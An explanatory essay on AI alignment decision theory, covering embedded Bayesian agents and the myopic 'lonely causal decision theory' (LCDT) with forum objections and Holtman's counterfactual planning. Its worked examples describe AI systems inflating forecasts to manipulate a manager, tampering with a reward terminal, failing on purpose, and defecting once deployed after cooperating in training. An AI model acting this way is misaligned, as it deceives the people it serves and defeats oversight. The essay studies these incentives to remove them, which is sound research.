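Meulemans and colleagues are interested in self-prediction because of its effects in groups of agents. An agent that shares a world with other learners has to predict them while they are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define "embedded Bayesian agents", whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the agent updates on both.

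They describe a range of ways to choose. At one end, the agent plans all its later actions and ignores its self-model. At the other, it plans one step and uses the self-model to predict the rest. In between, it plans k steps and uses the self-model after that. Two steps would be enough for the swimmer, because it would then compare swimming with sinking and see that it would swim. If it could give up at any of 20 strokes, it would have to plan 21 steps ahead for its doubts about itself to have no effect.

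All of these agents use action-evidential theory. Meulemans and colleagues prefer it to CDT because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. But relying on conditional probabilities has a drawback, since a sequence model's self-delusion comes from conditioning on its own actions.

Agents reach cooperation through their similarity. Two AI systems may share a base model, or two agents may have separately arrived at similar solutions to a problem. An embedded agent can learn that such a similarity exists and then treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

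Meulemans and colleagues also use Occam's razor to derive a tendency to expect similarity. Their ideal agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a description can be shorter if two agents in the universe share a program. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

The effect may be small at first. Suppose that a program takes 100 bits to describe, that "the other player runs the same program" takes 10 bits, and that each extra bit halves the weight. A copy is then 2^90 times as probable as any one unrelated program of the same length. But there are about 2^100 unrelated programs, so together they are about a thousand times as probable as a copy. Without evidence of a common origin or similar behaviour, the agent would have little reason to expect the other player to match it.

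Such agents need a different idea of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard one in game theory, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are correlated with those of others.
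- In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best given the similarities that really exist.

They credit Spohn's earlier "dependency equilibria" as one inspiration. They prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, and that under further conditions the agents approach an embedded equilibrium. To ensure that the hypotheses include the true universe, they construct a predictor that, like AIXI, is a mathematical ideal and can consistently predict agents that use it.

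In the twin prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of this kind, though it is not a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs used for Sam's twin, cooperating is the best response for a player who thinks the other will match its choice more than 75% of the time. If both players believe this and cooperate, each sees the other act as it expected.

However, the subjective definition also seems to allow mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will defect whatever it does. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 0, so both defect, and each correctly predicts what it sees. The convergence theorem guarantees accurate predictions only about what actually happens. Because neither player cooperates, neither finds out that its twin would have cooperated too, just as the swimmer who stays on the shore never finds out that it would have swum.

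## An agent that assumes it cannot influence later decisions

The swimmer would do better if it could predict its later choices more accurately. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes an agent that deliberately ignores how its present choice affects its own later choices and other people's. LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory".

### Cutting the arrows

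An LCDT agent compares its options as CDT does, but it changes the causal graph first. It cuts the last arrow in every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones.

Suppose an AI system sends a shop manager an honest or inflated sales forecast (A1). The forecast appears on the manager's screen (M), and the manager places a large or small order (H). The system then decides whether to run an advertising campaign (A2), which it does only if there is a large order to sell. The arrows are A1 → M → H → A2, and A1, H and A2 each have an arrow into the system's utility, U.

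With invented numbers, the manager places a large order with probability 0.9 after an inflated forecast and 0.3 after an honest one. A large order is worth 10 to the system and a campaign is worth 4, while inflating the forecast costs 1. The system chooses its forecast as follows:

1. It finds the paths from A1 to other decisions, which are A1 → M → H and A1 → M → H → A2.
2. It cuts the last arrow of each, M → H and H → A2. The arrow A1 → M stays, so the system still expects its forecast to appear on the screen.
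3. It gives H and A2 fixed probabilities by averaging over its prior beliefs about its own act. If it thought beforehand that it was equally likely to send either forecast, the probability of a large order is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and so is the probability of a campaign.
4. It scores each forecast by intervening on A1 in the cut graph.

| | Inflated forecast | Honest forecast |
|---|---|---|
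| CDT | −1 + 0.9 × 14 = 11.6 | 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 |
| LCDT | −1 + 0.6 × 14 = 7.4 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 |

A CDT agent inflates the forecast because this changes what the manager does. An LCDT agent assumes it cannot influence the manager's decision, so inflating the forecast only lowers its expected score, and it sends the honest one. A different prior would raise or lower the LCDT scores of both forecasts equally, so the agent would still send the honest one.

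### Why anyone would want such an agent

The proposal is meant to remove an AI system's reasons to deceive people. It is based on the doubt that anyone can define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so it uses a broader property that excludes deception. That property is myopia, which roughly means doing the obvious best thing now instead of planning ahead.

Simpler kinds of myopia have drawbacks. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, considers an imitator that gives no weight to future rewards. Such an agent would never imitate badly now to make its later work easier. But the LCDT post cites research by Krueger and colleagues showing that ignoring future rewards does not fully remove the incentive for such behaviour. A fixed planning horizon is also hard to set, since a short one makes the agent incompetent and a long one allows deception.

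An LCDT agent can still plan far ahead, as long as the plan doesn't work by changing anyone's decisions. The main proposed use of LCDT is imitation, which requires predicting what a person would do but not influencing that person. The preferred target for imitation is HCH, an idealised adviser made up of simulated humans who can consult further simulated humans.

### Two tests

In the basic imitation test, a human picks one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4. The agent gets 1 if it picks the same action and 0 otherwise, so it should pick the more likely action. Neither choice influences the other, so LCDT has no causal link to cut and gets the right answer, as CDT does.

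The self-modification version adds an earlier decision, in which the agent can change the algorithm it will use to choose. Ideally, it leaves the algorithm alone. A CDT agent sees no benefit in a change, because its present algorithm already picks the best action. LCDT cuts the arrow from the first decision to the second, so every possible change gets the same score. Assuming that an indifferent agent does whatever takes the least effort, an LCDT agent also makes no change.

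CDT and LCDT differ when self-modification can also alter the agent's internal model of the person it imitates. If HCH had the same 1/4 and 3/4 probabilities, a CDT agent could raise its expected score from 0.75 to 1 by making the model always pick one action. An LCDT agent expects no gain from this change, because the simulated humans in the model also count as decision-makers.

Iterated imitation tests whether an agent will fail on purpose. In every round but the last, the agent knows what the human will do and earns 1 by matching it. In the last round, the human copies the agent if the agent got every earlier round wrong, and otherwise acts at random. Take five rounds, with a prize of 20 for matching in the last one:

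imitating properly: 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14

failing on purpose: 0 + 20 = 20

A CDT agent makes mistakes on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes in each early round that its choice can't affect the human's last action or its own later ones. It therefore expects a mistake to reduce its reward by 1 and bring no benefit, so it imitates properly and earns 14. In the last round it may pick either action. This is the intended result, even though the LCDT agent earns less than the CDT agent.

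In another test, an agent goes through one stage of training and possibly one of deployment, but can't tell which it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game. Cooperating leads to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0. An agent that defects with probability d earns d + 4d(1 − d) on average, which is highest when d is 5/8. The post cites 1/3 as the usual answer, but that doesn't fit its stated payoffs. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect the overseer during training, so only deployment matters to it and it always defects. The post presents this as an advantage, because the developers would see the agent defect in training and could correct it.

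### Plans that need a later self

This assumption considerably limits what an LCDT agent can do. If a human has to approve its work, the agent is indifferent between good and bad answers because it expects the same approval for both. It also has no reason to ask someone to open a door. LCDT's proponents accept this limitation and propose imitation as its main use.

Longer projects depend on the agent's prior beliefs about itself. Suppose that starting a factory costs 5, that finishing it later brings in 20, and that the agent would always finish a factory it had started. CDT values starting at 15. LCDT cuts the arrow from the half-built factory to the later decision, and averages over the probability r that it would start in the first place. Starting is therefore worth

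20r − 5

The agent starts only if r is greater than 0.25. An agent that doubts it will start has a reason not to, and not starting confirms its doubt, as with Eve and the $100.

A commenter described a dilemma about this prior. If the agent assumes that it will do nothing after the present moment, it won't make long plans, but it also won't gather information or think a problem through in stages. If it assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, it will make long plans again. The authors called this a fair concern and said they didn't know where the prior should come from. They replied that the agent could still think in stages by simulating a system that does so, such as HCH.

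One variant lets the agent see its influence through a limited number of later decisions before the arrows are cut. Allowing even one such decision brought back deliberate failure in iterated imitation.

### The burned kite

The commenter Joe Collman raised a harder problem, in which an act changes what someone else *can* do. A man is flying a kite. The agent can make a friendly remark or burn the kite, and the man can then move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. Suppose the agent thought beforehand that it would burn the kite with probability 0.1. When it considers burning the kite, it must still assign probability 0.9 to the man having all three options, even though two of them require a kite.

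Collman argued that almost every act changes somebody's later options. An LCDT agent must then either believe that its acts have no effects or hold contradictory beliefs, for example that the kite is gone and that the man is probably still flying it.

Hubinger, who co-wrote the LCDT post, accepted the contradiction. He pointed out that it arises only while the agent is deciding, so the agent can still learn an accurate model of the world. He added that imitating HCH doesn't require changing anyone's options. His reply answers the objection for an agent that only imitates, but not for one that acts among people.

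Collman then suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes that its later self will produce the same output anyway. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm to its goals that came only through people's decisions, in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to make an agent honest about its faults, not well-behaved, and that developers would see the deletion in training and correct it. Collman doubted that they could find a version that behaved acceptably, since nearly any goal would produce such side effects.

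An agent can also change the result of a decision without changing the decision itself. If someone is about to press button A, the agent can swap the wires so that A does what B used to do. The path from the agent to the wiring contains no other decision, so LCDT doesn't cut it. The reply in defence of LCDT was that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, because it thinks nothing it does will affect which button the person presses.

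### One model for learning, another for planning

Another objection is that an agent clever enough to learn a causal graph would notice that the missing arrows should be there. The reply is that the agent does know about these arrows, because it learns with the full graph and cuts them only when it decides. LCDT also gives it no reason to replace its decision rule.

Koen Holtman, an engineer who commented on the post, had already developed a notation for agents of this kind. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses two diagrams where other work on causal influence diagrams uses one. The learning-world diagram shows the agent acting in its real environment and adding each result to a record, from which it learns to predict what its actions do. The planning-world diagram is a model built from those predictions, with decision and utility nodes. The agent finds the best action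 in the planning world and performs it in the real one. The designer can therefore make the planning world inaccurate on purpose without interfering with what the agent learns.

Holtman's main example is an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can update its reward function. With an accurate planning world, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or make none and use the terminal to give itself a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. It chooses to tamper with the terminal. Holtman then redraws the arrows in the planning world so that today's reward function scores all future steps. Tampering there would mean making 10 fewer paperclips for no gain, so the agent makes paperclips. People can still update the reward function in reality, and the agent then plans with the new one.

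Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a node if no change to that node's probability distribution would change the plan's expected utility. An agent is indifferent to any node downstream of its decisions that has no path to its utility. Q-learning's indifference to overrides also comes from a missing arrow.

In these terms, LCDT starts with a full causal influence diagram and produces its planning world by cutting the arrows into later decisions. Holtman noted that the post doesn't specify whether the prior may take account of events before the decision. He also suggested keeping the arrows into later decisions, cutting those out of them, and adding new nodes to supply predictions of what the agents will do.

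He didn't think the kite would make the calculation fail, since a causal model always produces some score. He pictured the man in the planning world still making the gestures of someone flying a kite, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. But such odd situations are far from anything in the agent's training, so the predicted scores may be badly wrong. He considered his own planning worlds more plausible because they change only the software that the agent imagines itself running.

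Cutting arrows works only on an agent that reasons causally. An agent that follows EDT would still treat its choice as evidence about its twin's. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* also notes this limit for its own analysis.

### Which nodes count as decisions

LCDT needs a graph in which someone has already marked the decisions. If the shop's system labels the manager's order as an ordinary event, the arrow M → H stays and only H → A2 goes. The scores become

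inflated: −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 10.4

honest: 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4

The system now inflates the forecast. "LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" acknowledges that all of LCDT's guarantees fail in such cases, for instance if the agent models a human as a mechanism with no part that counts as an agent.

Holtman expects the labels to be hard to find in a model a machine has learned, where one node might represent the people in a room together with the vases and conveyor belts. Someone would first have to split that node. He thinks imperfect labels would still prevent some manipulation.

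Automatic labelling can fail even on a small graph. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents, where each agent's decision affects only the other's utility. The first agent can benefit from its own decision only if the second responds to the rule behind it. Their labelling algorithm assumes that agents don't exploit this influence, so it wrongly marks the first agent's decision as a chance event. An LCDT agent using those labels would not cut the arrows into that decision.

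The LCDT post suggests teaching the agent to label things as people do, since people tend to see agents where there are none. Seeing too many agents is safer than missing real ones, but it makes the agent less capable. For example, if it labelled its reward sensor as a decision-maker, it would see no way to earn reward through that sensor.

The same difficulty affects imitation. Collman argued that a simulation that behaves exactly like an agent should count as one. An LCDT agent would then misjudge how changes to other parts of its simulation affected the simulated agent. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He hoped that finite factored sets, another mathematical framework for inferring causal structure, would help divide a decision into smaller computations.

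### After 2021

The original case for LCDT uses hand-drawn graphs and no trained agent. In a later discussion, Hubinger made the more limited claim that LCDT shows that myopia is no harder to specify than agency. Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful.

Forum posts were still linking to the LCDT proposal in April 2026, including Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*. That post starts from the opposite problem, a model that is already short-sighted and whose goals cover only results that people can check soon. To get a forecast of a distant event, the post proposes asking the model what it will predict at the next time step and rewarding it for how closely its answer matches that later prediction. Only the last forecast is scored against the real outcome. Each earlier reward therefore depends on a later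 forecast, so a model that could influence its later forecasts might try to make them easier to predict. An LCDT agent would see no benefit in this, because it assumes it cannot influence its later decisions.
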